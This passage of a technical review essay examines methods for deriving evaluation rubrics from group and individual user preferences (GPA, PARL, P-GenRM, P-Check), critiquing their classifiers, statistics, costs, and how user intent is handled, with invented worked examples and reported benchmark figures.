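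But the check shows only that a person and a model label the same text the same way. Nobody asked the users how much programming they knew. An experienced programmer who types a short, careless question may look like a novice to both. Each label also applies to a conversation rather than a person, so someone who is expert in Python but new to Docker could appear in both groups. This may be an advantage for a preference rubric, since what people want explained depends on what they already know about the subject.

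A more serious problem is that the group label and the preference come from the same text. The classifier's definition of a novice includes asking questions that simple definitions, examples or facts can answer. A finding that novices want simple definitions may therefore just restate the classifier's definition, and some of GPA's findings about experts and novices are probably true by construction. The comparison by country doesn't have this problem, because the location comes from outside the conversation.

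The classifier also put 75 per cent of the WildChat conversations in the expert group, but only 27.5 per cent of the Copilot ones. WildChat may attract more technical users, or people may write differently to the two assistants and the classifier may respond to that difference in style. Either way, "novice" may not describe the same kind of user in both logs.

### Examples of criteria

In the Copilot programming conversations, aspects such as specificity and error handling had high ratings (4 or 5), while aspects such as the use of examples and visual aids had low ratings (1 or 2). Mondal and colleagues read the low ratings as a sign that experts and novices don't differ on those aspects.

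The low rating for visual aids does not match the claim in the same paper's introduction that novice programmers need visual scaffolds and experts prefer terse tips. A persona prompt would probably have led a model to make the same assumption about novices. The log did not support it, or at least contained too little about visual aids for the model to find a difference. This is some evidence that the extraction does more than repeat common beliefs about beginners. It may help that the comparison prompt refers to the users only as "Group 1" and "Group 2".

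The writing rubrics look more like stereotypes. According to the rubrics, when people asked the assistant to continue a story, users in the USA preferred detailed, structured script outlines, while users in China preferred something more imaginative and full of action. When people asked for help with writing, users in the USA liked historical detail with personal anecdotes, and users in China liked plain summaries. Several of these items refer to "Western" and "Eastern" users, although the data come from two countries. Either the country names reached the model despite the neutral prompt, or the model inferred them from the explanations, or someone reworded the items afterwards.

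Some items describe very small differences. In one, both groups value cultural resonance, but Eastern users place more weight on poetic elements. In another, both groups enjoy humorous titles. It is hard to see how an assistant could act on such criteria, or how a judge could use them to mark an answer.

A group's rubric also depends on which group it is compared with. Mondal and colleagues also compared users in the USA with users in India, and the item on continuing stories was almost word for word the same, with Indian users now wanting the more imaginative and action-packed version. Users in China and India may share this taste, or the item may mostly describe what is unusual about requests from the USA, in which case users in any other country would also have seemed to want more imaginative stories. We can't distinguish these explanations using a rubric built from contrasts unless we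 also compare against a third group or the whole population.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Step 6 is expensive. With N explanations from one group and N′ from the other, GPA makes about N/m minibatches of the first and N′/m of the second, and compares every pair. The number of comparisons for one intent is therefore about

(N / m) × (N′ / m) = N N′ / m².

If both groups double in size and m stays the same, the number of comparisons quadruples.

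The Copilot programming data has 1,980 expert and 5,220 novice conversations left after a tenth is set aside for testing. Suppose that each yields one explanation and that all share one intent. Minibatches of 20 then give 99 expert and 261 novice batches, and comparing every expert batch with every novice batch takes 99 × 261 = 25,839 comparisons. Each comparison needs the list of aspects from the one before, so the calls have to run one after another. At ten seconds a call, they would take about three days.

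Minibatches of 200 give 10 expert and 27 novice batches, or 270 comparisons. Each prompt is ten times as long, so the total amount of text falls less than the number of calls, but the model still processes only about a tenth as many explanations.

These figures are only illustrative, because Mondal and colleagues don't give the minibatch size m in the main text or the appendix. The real number of comparisons would also be lower, because the programming conversations cover several intents and GPA compares groups only within an intent. Splitting the same explanations evenly over three intents cuts the total to a third, or 8,613 comparisons with minibatches of 20. Many conversations also contain no signal to explain. If Copilot users reacted as rarely as the WildChat users in WildFeedback, only about one conversation in eight would yield any explanation.

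Mondal and colleagues suggest either enlarging the minibatches as the log grows or comparing only some of the pairs. The second seems better, because matching each of the 261 novice batches with a single expert batch would keep the prompts short and take 261 comparisons, about as many as with minibatches of 200. With minibatches that large, a model given 400 explanations at once may miss an aspect that only a few mention.

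A third remedy is to use less data. Mondal and colleagues extracted rubrics from WildChat programming samples of five sizes, then measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers written with the rubric to its answers written without it.

| Examples used for the rubric | Win rate over the model without a rubric |
|---|---|
| 100 | 34% |
| 500 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 1,500 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 57% |

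They conclude that performance is stable from about 1,000 examples. Most of the gain had come by 500, and the next 500 added only three points. If 1,000 examples are enough, the quadratic growth in comparisons matters much less. Split equally between two groups, they would make 25 minibatches of 20 per group, and comparing each minibatch from one group with each from the other would take 625 comparisons.

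In the first row, with 100 examples, the rubric won only about a third of the comparisons, so it may well have made the answers worse. A small sample probably produces criteria that reflect a few talkative users, and the model follows them. Developers interested in a small group, such as blind programmers or speakers of a minority language, could easily have this little data, and they would do better to use no rubric than one drawn from a hundred conversations.

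The curve comes from one subject in one log. It measures the answers rather than the rubrics, so the criteria might keep changing between 1,000 and 2,000 examples without affecting the judge's decisions. A flat win rate also doesn't show that the rubric has captured everything the groups want, because the limit could equally be how well an 8-billion-parameter model follows a list of instructions.

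### Shuffling the labels

A model asked to list the differences between two batches of text will usually find some. To test whether GPA's criteria depend on who is in each group, Mondal and colleagues shuffled the expert and novice labels and extracted the rubrics again. If the original criteria reflected real differences between experts and novices, they should mostly disappear after shuffling, because both groups then contain the same mix of users.

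For most intents, the shuffled labels gave fewer valid criteria than the real ones. In the earlier version of the paper, Mondal and colleagues describe three separate shuffles and report that the number of valid criteria fell "often to zero". They show the results in a chart and give no counts in the text or the appendix. They interpret the fall as evidence that the rubrics are robust.

The result is encouraging, but the shuffled labels still produced some valid criteria. Shuffling removes any systematic difference between the groups, so these criteria are all false alarms, and their number gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms the real rubric contains. If the correct labels gave ten criteria for some intent and the shuffled labels gave three on average, then about three of the ten might be noise, and we couldn't tell from the rubric which three.

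Chance alone can produce such differences, especially with small minibatches. If 30 per cent of all explanations include a request for numbered steps, regardless of who wrote the message, two random minibatches of 20 will contain six such explanations each on average. But in about one pair in eight, the counts will differ by five or more, for example nine against four. A model that receives only those two batches could reasonably classify this difference as remarkable. With minibatches of 200, a gap of the same proportion would almost never occur by chance, which is another reason the unreported minibatch size matters.

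Three shuffles are also very few. The permutation test in statistics uses the same idea, usually with a thousand or more shuffles, and measures how often a shuffled result is as large as the real one. With only three, the real labels would give the largest result a quarter of the time even if they were meaningless. Agreement across several intents makes such a chance result less likely, but a proper test would need many more runs. A developer could also use that test to set GPA's threshold, raising ℓ until the shuffled labels gave, say, one criterion for every twenty that the real labels gave.

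The chart counts "valid" criteria, and a model judges validity using a separate prompt. If that prompt names the groups, the model may reject criteria that contradict its prior assumptions about experts and novices. Shuffled rubrics would then score badly because they are unexpected, and true but surprising criteria might be rejected too.

Even a perfect result would show only that the two groups differ systematically, not that they differ in preferences. For example, within "code debugging", experts may bring harder bugs than novices, and harder bugs need longer explanations whoever is asking. Shuffling removes this difference along with any difference in preference, so the test can't separate the two. Comparing experts and novices who asked nearly the same question would be more informative, but it would leave much less data.

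### Two users who want the same thing

Mondal and colleagues illustrate the extraction with two conversations about debugging, which are themselves a hard case. In one, a Python script reports that a key is missing from a dictionary. The assistant explains the error and suggests checking that the key exists, and the user replies that they have already printed the keys and it is there. In the other, a C++ program crashes when it reads from an array. The assistant suggests checking the indices, and the user replies that they have done so and expected something more specific.

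One of these users is labelled an expert and the other a novice. According to the paper, the model infers that the expert wants "more detailed explanation beyond the obvious suggestions" and that the novice wants "deeper analysis rather than generic debugging tips". These are the same preference in different words. Both users had tried the obvious remedy before asking and were annoyed to hear it again. If the log contained only these two explanations, the right rating would be 1 and the rubric should be empty.

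The rubric beside the example lists verification, simplicity, step-by-step guidance and technical depth, but neither user asked for simplicity or for steps. The figure is a sketch of the method, and a real rubric would draw on many more conversations, which may well have contained such requests. Still, nothing in the example accounts for those two aspects, and the model may have added them based on generalizations about novices. GPA could guard against this by storing, with each criterion, the explanations that led to it. A developer could then read them and delete any criterion that had none.

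The example also shows that an explanation such as "wants more detail" is relative to the answer the user just received. If the assistant already gives experts longer answers because they write longer questions, an expert and a novice who both want more detail are asking for different amounts of it. Conversely, an expert who complains of too much explanation and a novice who complains of too little might both be happy with an answer halfway between the ones they got. The comparison step cannot detect either case because it receives only the explanations, not the answers.

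### Group preferences without written criteria

Mondal and colleagues describe GPA as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to use satisfaction signals from large conversation logs to align a model with groups. Earlier work on groups mostly did not use written criteria. *Group Preference Optimization*, for example, starts from data on each group's known preferences for answers. It turns each prompt and answer into an embedding x, pairs it with the group's preference y, and trains a separate module on many groups at once, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. Given a few pairs (x, y) from a new group, the module predicts how that group would judge other answers.

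This approach has two advantages over GPA. It needs only a few examples from a new group, because the module has learned from other groups how preferences tend to go together. It also needs no second group for comparison, so it can learn preferences that everyone shares as well as those that set a group apart. Its disadvantage is that it produces numerical predictions. If the module had learned that novices dislike technical terms, a developer could find this out only by testing the module on many pairs of answers.

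## Rubrics for a single user

A rubric for novices that rewards numbered steps doesn't suit a novice who finds them patronizing. Researchers can avoid this problem by deriving the criteria from one person's history. They then don't have to decide who counts as an expert, but they have far less data. GPA's rubrics probably made answers worse when they came from 100 examples, and few people leave even that many usable reactions in a log.

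Three methods from 2026 deal with the shortage in roughly the same way. Each trains a language model on many users' histories until it can write useful criteria from a few examples, then gives it one person's history.

### How PARL builds a rubric

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, a method for judging whether a model has written something the way a particular person would. The user histories are Amazon reviews by 2,242 people, Reddit posts by 2,452 and news headlines by 827, rather than conversations with an assistant.

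Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads up to ten of a user's latest texts and proposes ten criteria. The model is instructed to write criteria that a judge can mark yes or no, that describe how the person writes rather than what they write about, and that wouldn't fit just anyone. One film reviewer's rubric included casual language with many contractions, loosely joined sentences, and a habit of judging films by their entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families.

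A judge then checks each candidate against each of the texts it came from. PARL keeps a criterion r only if enough of them meet it:

R = {r : share of the user's past texts that meet r ≥ τ}.

Qiu and colleagues suggest a high threshold τ, such as 1.0, at which a single exception removes the criterion. If a habit shows up in 90 per cent of a person's texts, and each text is independent of the others, it appears in all of a set of ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A habit that shows up in half of the person's texts would do so about once in a thousand times. The filter therefore removes most accidental patterns, along with any preference that holds only for some kinds of task.

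The filter can't detect whether a criterion is particular to the user. "Writes in English" would pass it for nearly everyone in these datasets. PARL deals with this during training, by comparing the user's own writing with imitations. It takes a text by the user that was not among the ten, and has several language models write their own versions. These range from a model that knows nothing about the user to models fine-tuned on users' histories. The judge scores every version from 0 to 1, using the average probability it gives to "yes" across the criteria. If S0 is the score of the user's own text and S1 to Sm are the scores of the imitations, the margin product is

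Γ = σ(κ(S0 − S1)) × ... × σ(κ(S0 − Sm)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns each gap into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and κ sets how sharply it reacts. Suppose there are three imitations, κ is 10, and the user's text leads them by 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The product is then

0.881 × 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.322.

The imitation that ties with the user halves the product, however low the others score. A rubric that only tells the user apart from clumsy imitations therefore scores low. Qiu and colleagues set κ to 20, which raises the first two factors to 0.982 and 0.881 and the product to 0.432, but the tie still halves it.

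They tried two rewards based on this product. PARL-B uses the product alone, and PARL-A multiplies it by S0, the score of the user's own text. Both also multiply by 10, and halve the reward if only one criterion survived the filter. For example, with κ at 10 again, one rubric might score the user's text 0.9 and the imitations 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, while another scores the user's text 0.6 and the imitations 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The gaps are the same, so PARL-B gives both rubrics 3.22. PARL-A gives the first 2.90 and the second 1.93, because it also rewards rubrics that describe the user well. In training, the model writes five rubrics per user, and reinforcement learning moves it towards the ones with above-average rewards.

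### How well PARL recognizes a user

For the main test, Qiu and colleagues took each user's most recent text and had a much larger model judge it against the rubric. A text passes only if it meets every criterion. The table gives the share of texts that passed with PARL-A.

| Task | User's own texts | Best imitation | Model with no user history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
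| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily distinguish users' writing from generic writing, but barely from the best imitations. On Amazon, the margin of 2.6 points amounts to about 58 of the 2,242 users. The small margin may not be due to a flaw in the rubrics, since a perfect imitation should pass as often as the original, and nobody knows how close these imitations are. PARL-B had a wider margin on headlines (5.4 points) and narrower ones on Amazon (0.3) and Reddit (3.6).

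Training helped most by getting the model to write criteria that survived the filter. Without training, the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote at least one such criterion for only 49.1 per cent of Amazon users. PARL-A raised this to 99.3 per cent and increased the average number of surviving criteria from 0.7 to 4. Users' own texts passed the untrained model's rubrics as often as the trained model's, at 93.1 per cent, but the untrained model's rubrics were much shorter, and the best imitation passed them almost as often, at 93.0 per cent.

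The margin product was essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for criteria that the user's own text met, it learned to write ten criteria that almost any text met. In the Amazon data, every review written with no knowledge of the user passed. Rewarding longer rubrics raised the average to 6.6 criteria, but the best imitation then passed slightly more often than the user's own text.

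The strongest imitations in the table come from methods that PARL also trained against, which could make the result look better than it is. But methods it had not trained against did no better. The best of them passed 86.7 per cent of the time on Amazon. Qiu and colleagues also report that a rubric writer trained on film and book reviews still separated users from imitations when given music reviews by people who were not in its training data.

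A more serious gap is that these tests compare the user's reviews only with reviews written by language models. A criterion such as "contains run-on sentences" may distinguish people from models but not one person from another, and it would still earn a good reward. Scoring other users' reviews against the same rubric would show how much of the margin is specific to this user.

Even an entirely personal rubric would describe how someone writes, which may not be how they want an assistant to write to them. The novice who asked "where do I put this file?" writes short, informal questions. PARL might turn that into "uses short, informal sentences", when the novice needs the name of a folder. PARL measures the right thing for a tool that drafts reviews in the user's voice. Its results also show that a model can learn to extract stable criteria from ten texts, but they don't show that these are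 the criteria a user cares about when reading an assistant's answers.

### PRISM

The other two methods learn from people's choices between answers. Both use PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. Its participants filled in a detailed survey and then talked live with various language models, often about values and controversial topics. At each turn they saw several answers, rated them from 1 to 100, and said how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered. Researchers use the ratings to pair preferred answers with rejected ones, leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings.

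PRISM is much closer to ordinary assistant use than reviews are, and it links each choice to a known person. It also avoids much of the guesswork in the satisfaction labels, because participants gave the ratings themselves. The benchmark version has 720 users, and the usual companion set has 131 users from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). On both, the task is to predict which of two answers the user preferred, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

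Researchers can use the survey to test how much a user's own account of their preferences helps. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of information about PRISM users, using 15 per cent of the data.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographic details | 63.3% |
| The user's ratings of which qualities matter | 63.6% |
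| A persona that o3 inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| The user's instructions for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| The persona, the instructions and the ratings together | 66.2% |

The users' own instructions added less than two points. One user asked for an AI that is kind, respectful and truthful, which is hard to apply when both answers are kind and respectful. The persona inferred from past choices did almost as well as the instructions and requires no survey.

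### P-GenRM and similar users

P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Alibaba, reads three of a user's past choices, each with the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. From these it writes a persona suited to the current question and a rubric of weighted criteria, then scores two candidate answers.

| Criterion | Weight when asking for music | Weight when asking about moral responsibility |
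|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Fluency and clarity | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | not listed |
| Diversity of ideas | 10 | not listed |
| Philosophical engagement | not listed | 15 |
| Values and tone | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

Both rubrics give most of their weight to qualities that nearly everyone wants. Helpfulness, accuracy and fluency account for 65 points of the music rubric and 75 of the other. GPA would have left such criteria out. Including them helps prevent P-GenRM from preferring a wrong answer written in a style the user likes, but it also means that much of the score has little to do with this user.

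Training begins with examples that o3 wrote, filtered for quality. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for picking the answer the user preferred and, with half that weight, for reasoning that a judge finds consistent with the user's stated preferences. If a user has stated none, a model infers them from the user's history. The last stage of training uses harder pairs of answers.

Three choices are little evidence, so P-GenRM also borrows from similar users. It turns the preference analyses into numerical vectors and groups them into 50 clusters. For a new question, it writes m rubrics for the user and n more from the histories of the n most similar people in the same cluster. An answer's final score is

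average score on the m own rubrics + average score on the n borrowed rubrics.

The table compares it with other judges built on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues published in 2025, writes a free-text persona from a user's past choices.

| Judge | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, knows nothing about the user | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Prompted, with a SynthesizeMe persona | 54.7% | 61.1% |
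| Trained reward model, knows nothing about the user | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Trained reward model, with a SynthesizeMe persona | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM with 16 own and 8 borrowed rubrics | 68.1% | 75.9% |

P-GenRM comes first on both sets, but the third row puts this in perspective. A reward model trained on everyone's choices, with no idea whose answers it was judging, already reached 63.3 per cent on PRISM. P-GenRM added two points to that with a single rubric and almost five with 24. Most of what these judges can predict is what PRISM's participants like in general. (Group Preference Optimization, which predicts choices without written criteria, scored 57.3 per cent.)

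The extra rubrics also seem to help mainly because there are more of them. With 16 rubrics, all written for the user, accuracy was 66.7 per cent on PRISM and 73.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena. Replacing half of them with borrowed ones raised accuracy to 67.4 and 74.9 per cent. The gain was about one standard error on PRISM and less than one on Chatbot Arena. With 32 of the user's own rubrics, accuracy came within half a point of the best result.

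Borrowed rubrics were a poor substitute for the user's own. Using eight borrowed rubrics and none of the user's own scored 57.7 per cent on PRISM. Combining sixteen borrowed rubrics with sixteen of the user's own did worse than using a single rubric from the user. The formula gives the borrowed average the same weight whatever n is, so the most likely reason is that even the sixteenth closest user is not very similar to this one.

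### P-Check and criteria that tell users apart

*P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trains a small model to write a new checklist for each user and question. Starting from pairs of answers in PRISM, a language model summarizes the user's general preferences, then writes criteria that the preferred answer meets and the rejected one fails. Some of these criteria only catch errors that anyone would object to, so *P-Check* weights each criterion by how well it separates this user from others.

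It finds three users whose preferences are far from this user's on the question at hand, and has a model write the answer each of them would want. These answers join the rejected one in a pool of negatives. A judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. P-Check then removes one criterion at a time and measures how much closer the negatives come to the preferred answer:

saliency of c = N(without c) / P(without c) − N / P,

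where P is the preferred answer's total score and N is the negatives' average total. Here is an invented example for the novice with the .env file.

| Criterion | Preferred answer | Average of the negatives | Saliency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the steps | 9 | 3 | 13/17 − 16/26 = 0.149 | 0.74 |
| Prints both files in full | 8 | 4 | 12/18 − 16/26 = 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Gives a command that works | 9 | 9 | 7/17 − 16/26 = −0.204 | 0 |

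P-Check sets negative saliencies to zero and rescales the rest into weights that add up to one. A criterion has positive saliency only if it separates the answers better than the checklist as a whole does. The working-command criterion gets no weight because every answer has a working command. A criterion on which the preferred answer led by 9 to 8 would also get no weight, even though it favours that answer.

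For training, P-Check converts the weights into the labels "essential", "important" and "optional". The small 3-billion-parameter model learns to write a labelled checklist from only the user's summary and the question. A judge applying the checklist still gives "optional" criteria some weight, so a working command may still influence the judgment.

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani et al., 2025) works in the opposite direction. It starts with general criteria, such as factual accuracy, and uses the user's profile to adjust their weights, so correctness is included from the start. The risk is that most of the weight will stay on what everybody wants, as in the P-GenRM example.

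Seo and Lee trained P-Check only on PRISM users and tested it on unseen PRISM users, Chatbot Arena, and BESPOKE, a benchmark of personalized answers from search assistants. The figures are from the January 2026 preprint, with Llama 3 8B as the judge.

| What the judge receives | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| SynthesizeMe persona | 55.2% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
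| Free-form reasoning from a trained model | 55.5% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| P-Check without saliency weights | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% |
| P-Check | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because both use the same information about the user. Writing this information as a checklist instead of free-form reasoning added about three to five points, and the weights added another three to nine. Scores fell by two to three points when the distant users' answers were left out but the weights were kept. The checklists also helped stronger judges such as GPT-4o, which improved from 58.9 to 64.8 per cent on PRISM.

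P-Check scores 65.1 per cent on PRISM, almost the same as P-GenRM's 65.3, although the judges and training setups differ. P-GenRM scores much higher on Chatbot Arena, but unlike P-Check, it was trained on data from that benchmark.

### How much history one user needs

PARL needs between five and ten texts from a user. On Amazon reviews, the best imitation passed more often than the reviewer's own writing, by 1.8 points with no past texts and by 0.7 with two. With five texts, the reviewer led by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The lead grew to 1.9 points with eight texts and 2.6 with ten. The filter may explain part of this. A feature that appears in half of someone's writing has a one in four chance of appearing in both of two texts, so many coincidental features pass the filter when there are few texts.

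P-GenRM needs fewer examples. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8 per cent with one past choice, 64.6 with two, 72.7 with three and 72.5 with four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that at least three choices are needed to see a consistent pattern. However, the eight-point jump from two to three is surprisingly large and comes from a test set of 131 users. The experiment would be worth repeating on PRISM before treating three as a general rule.

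P-GenRM may need less history because a choice contains more information than a text. A choice includes a rejected answer to the same question, which the model can compare with the chosen one, whereas a review doesn't show what its writer would have disliked. P-Check also uses histories of choices, and Seo and Lee report that its accuracy stayed fairly stable even for the users with the least history, while other methods got worse.

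Zhang and colleagues also tested three-item histories on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from Stack Exchange sites. P-GenRM ranked the answers of six language models, and they compared its ranking with a reference ranking. The reference came from three advanced models that were told what each asker wanted, not from the askers themselves. The average rank correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for a Qwen model about thirty times larger. With six models to rank, the correlation can change only in steps of 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead in two of the three subject areas and one step behind in the other, so the test shows little more than that the two models perform about equally.

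None of the three methods starts from an ordinary conversation log. PARL needs texts written by the user, and the other two need choices between answers. At WildFeedback's rate of one signal in eight multi-turn conversations, collecting three signals would take about 24 conversations. Three choices from PRISM are probably much more informative than three such signals, because nobody has to infer the preference from a complaint or a thank-you.

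### A list or a summary

A method could also summarize the user in prose instead of producing a list of criteria. PLUS, presented at ICLR 2026, learns to write a free-text summary of a user from past conversations, which a reward model then uses to score answers. The summary might record that the user is new to Docker and gets frustrated by jargon, and the reward model has to infer what that implies for the answer it is scoring.

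Seo and Lee gave several models either a persona or a checklist for each of 100 users. Both were written using some of the user's real choices and checked by people. With neither, the models picked the preferred answer 52 to 57 per cent of the time. With the persona they reached 66 to 69 per cent, and with the checklist 81 to 87 per cent. In a separate test, the models had to infer the criteria themselves by choosing between the right checklist and one that justified the rejected answer, and they did barely better than chance. A judge with only a summary of the user has to make much the same inference every time it scores an answer.

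However, each checklist came from the same user's other choices on the same question, while the persona was a general profile, so some of the gap must come from that closer fit rather than the list format. The same is true of the SynthesizeMe rows in the two accuracy tables, since P-GenRM and P-Check write new criteria for every question. Nobody has yet compared a list and a summary that are equally specific to the question.

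In practice, systems use a user summary and a list of criteria together. P-Check writes its checklist from a summary of the user, and P-GenRM writes a persona first and derives the criteria from it. Developers could keep the summary and generate a list from it whenever they need to judge a response.

A list is easier to correct and also easier to hold fixed. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which evaluates role-playing chatbots, builds a rubric from one user's data, freezes it, and scores replies without consulting the history again. It scores general quality separately, so a good fit with the user can't mask a bad reply. A judge that reads the raw history each time is less reliable. When Qiu and colleagues gave a large model the same histories PARL used and asked for a score from 1 to 5, it rated some generic Reddit posts above the users' own.

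A list loses whatever doesn't fit into separate statements. Seo and Lee give subtle tone, pacing and "feel" as examples. A user may like answers that sound like a patient colleague. One sentence in a summary might capture that, but no set of yes-or-no items quite does. Mistakes also do more damage in a list, because the judge applies every criterion. If P-Check wrongly infers that the novice wants brevity, the judge will mark down every long answer. The same mistake made in passing in a summary might have less effect, though it would be harder to find.

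A fixed list also covers only the situations its author foresaw. The criterion "explains what a .env file is" helps with one question, while the description "new to Docker" lets a capable model infer that the user will need help with networking too. P-Check and P-GenRM avoid this limit by writing criteria after receiving the question, but the user then has no fixed list to read and correct in advance.

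## How the user's intent enters the rubric

A programmer may want a two-line answer when a script fails but several pages when learning statistics. The criterion "keeps answers short" would then suit some of this person's requests and not others. Methods for extracting rubrics therefore take the user's intent into account, but researchers use "intent" to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of intent

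Intent can mean the type of task, such as debugging code or writing an email. Mondal and colleagues use the word this way in GPA, where an intent is a domain plus a task. Many people make the same type of request, so a researcher can pool their requests.

Intent can also mean the goal behind a single request. Two people may ask for help with a failing script, one because a report is due in ten minutes and the other because the same error keeps coming back. The task type is the same, but the first person needs a fix and the second needs an explanation.

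Finally, the user's goal can change during the conversation. Someone who asked for a code fix may read it, become curious, and start asking how Python dictionaries work.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, use a notation that separates the three. They write an intent as

I = (f, C),

where f is the kind of task, such as buying a product, and C is the set of conditions that the result has to meet, such as a colour and a maximum price. Two shoppers can share f and differ in C, and a shopper who changes their mind moves from one C to another. The notation suits shopping because a program can check a colour or a price. Whether a user has understood an explanation is much harder to write as a condition.

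### How logs get their intent labels

Conversation logs don't come with intent labels, so a model has to supply them. For this step, Mondal and colleagues cite TnT-LLM, a method that Wan and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024. A language model summarizes a sample of conversations, proposes categories based on a first batch of summaries, and revises the categories as it reads more batches. It then labels a sample of conversations. A small conventional classifier is trained on these labels and can then label the rest of the log with little compute. Wan and colleagues applied the method to conversations with Bing Copilot.

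Categories made this way depend on the log, and they can overlap. Mondal and colleagues chart expert and novice preferences for three tasks, two of which are called "information requests" and "information seeking", names a classifier could easily confuse. They compared GPT-4o's expertise labels with a person's, but they don't report a similar check for the intent labels.

GPA also gives each logged conversation only one intent label, so a conversation that begins with a bug and turns into a lesson counts as one or the other. The data does include the goal behind the request, because GPA prompts GPT-4o to describe the user's intent and expectations when it explains the user's reaction. But GPA sorts these explanations by task type, so "wants it working in ten minutes" and "wants to understand the error" both go into the debugging set.

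### What separate rubrics gain and cost

The best argument for keeping a separate rubric for each task type is that different groups bring different tasks to the assistant, and a pooled rubric can mistake a difference in tasks for a difference in preferences. In this invented example, experts and novices have the same preferences.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests about debugging (the rest are about learning) | 75% | 25% |
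| Want a short answer when debugging | 80% | 80% |
| Want a short answer when learning | 20% | 20% |
| Want a short answer over all requests | 65% | 35% |

Comparing all requests at once would make it look as if experts like short answers and novices like long ones. An expert who asked to learn something would then get a short answer, though 80 per cent of experts don't want one in that situation. If GPA compares the groups within each task, the difference disappears and both rubrics are correctly empty.

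In the earlier version of their paper, Mondal and colleagues tested whether intent labels matter by extracting rubrics from the Copilot expert and novice conversations with and without the labels. They then gave each set of rubrics to Gemma, a small Google model, and had GPT-4o compare Gemma's answers while playing an expert or a novice. They report a "notable drop" in the win rate without the labels. This is the only study discussed here that measures the effect of removing the labels, but the win rates appear only in a bar chart, with no table in the appendix.

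The experiment also doesn't show which part of the intent matters. Mondal and colleagues used Copilot conversations about programming and education, but they don't say whether the rubrics without intent labels mixed the two domains or only tasks within a domain. They found elsewhere that experts in education valued comprehensiveness and critical analysis, while expert programmers cared about specificity and error handling. If the rubrics mixed domains, the drop shows that a rubric for teaching suits programming badly, which is a much weaker claim than saying debugging and learning need separate rubrics. The judge's prompt also specified only the domain, so the judge had to infer the task from the conversation.

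On balance, the argument for separate rubrics seems right, but it rests more on the reasoning about pooled data than on this experiment.

The main cost is that each rubric draws on fewer conversations. Mondal and colleagues had 720 writing conversations from users in China to extract rubrics from, and divided them between writing assistance and creative content. An even split would leave 360 conversations for each. If one in eight contained a reaction that GPA could use, as in WildFeedback, each rubric would rest on 45 explanations from Chinese users, and even 100 examples were too few for GPA's programming rubrics. (Those 100 examples may themselves have covered several tasks, so the number needed for each task could be lower.)

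The other drawback is that errors in the intent labels do harm at two stages. During extraction, a wrong label puts an explanation in the wrong set and blurs the difference between tasks. When the assistant answers a user, a wrong label selects the wrong rubric. If the right rubric improves an answer by a certain amount and the wrong one worsens it by the same amount, a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time delivers only 60 per cent of the possible gain (0.8 − 0.2), and one that is right half the time delivers none of it.

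A developer could reduce both problems by starting with a few broad task types and splitting one only when there is enough data to show that its users want different things. GPA doesn't do this, because it takes the categories as given.

### One user with two preferences

We can use the programmer from the start of this section to compare methods that handle intent differently. Suppose we have ten past answers they liked, seven short ones about bugs and three long ones about statistics. The outcomes below follow from how each method works, not from an experiment.

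| Method | Next request is about a bug | Next request is about statistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | Short, if experts want shorter fixes than novices do | Long, if novices want longer lessons than experts do |
| PARL, threshold 1 | No criterion on length | No criterion on length |
| PARL, threshold 0.7 | Short | Short |
| P-GenRM | Short, if the sampled history shows it | Long, if the sampled history shows it |
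| P-Check | Short, if the user summary mentions it | Long, if the user summary mentions it |

GPA can serve this user only through the groups. The programmer can count as an expert when debugging and as a novice when learning statistics, and so get a suitable rubric for each task. This fails if experts and novices both want short fixes, because GPA's debugging rubric then has no criterion for length. GPA never compares two tasks within one group, so it can't detect a preference that depends only on the task.

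PARL extracts criteria from texts that a person wrote, but the same filter could run on answers that a person liked. If seven of ten liked answers meet the criterion "Stays under fifty words", a threshold of 1 removes it, along with the criterion for long explanations, because neither holds for all ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 restores the length limit but also applies it to answers about statistics.

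The strict threshold can also let a wrong criterion through. If nine in ten of this person's requests were about bugs, ten random past answers would have a 35 per cent chance of all being about bugs. "Stays under fifty words" would then pass the filter and shorten the lessons too. The published tests of PARL don't reveal such problems, because each dataset contains only one kind of text, such as reviews. Running the filter separately for each task type would fix this, but PARL needs at least five texts, and this user has only three about statistics.

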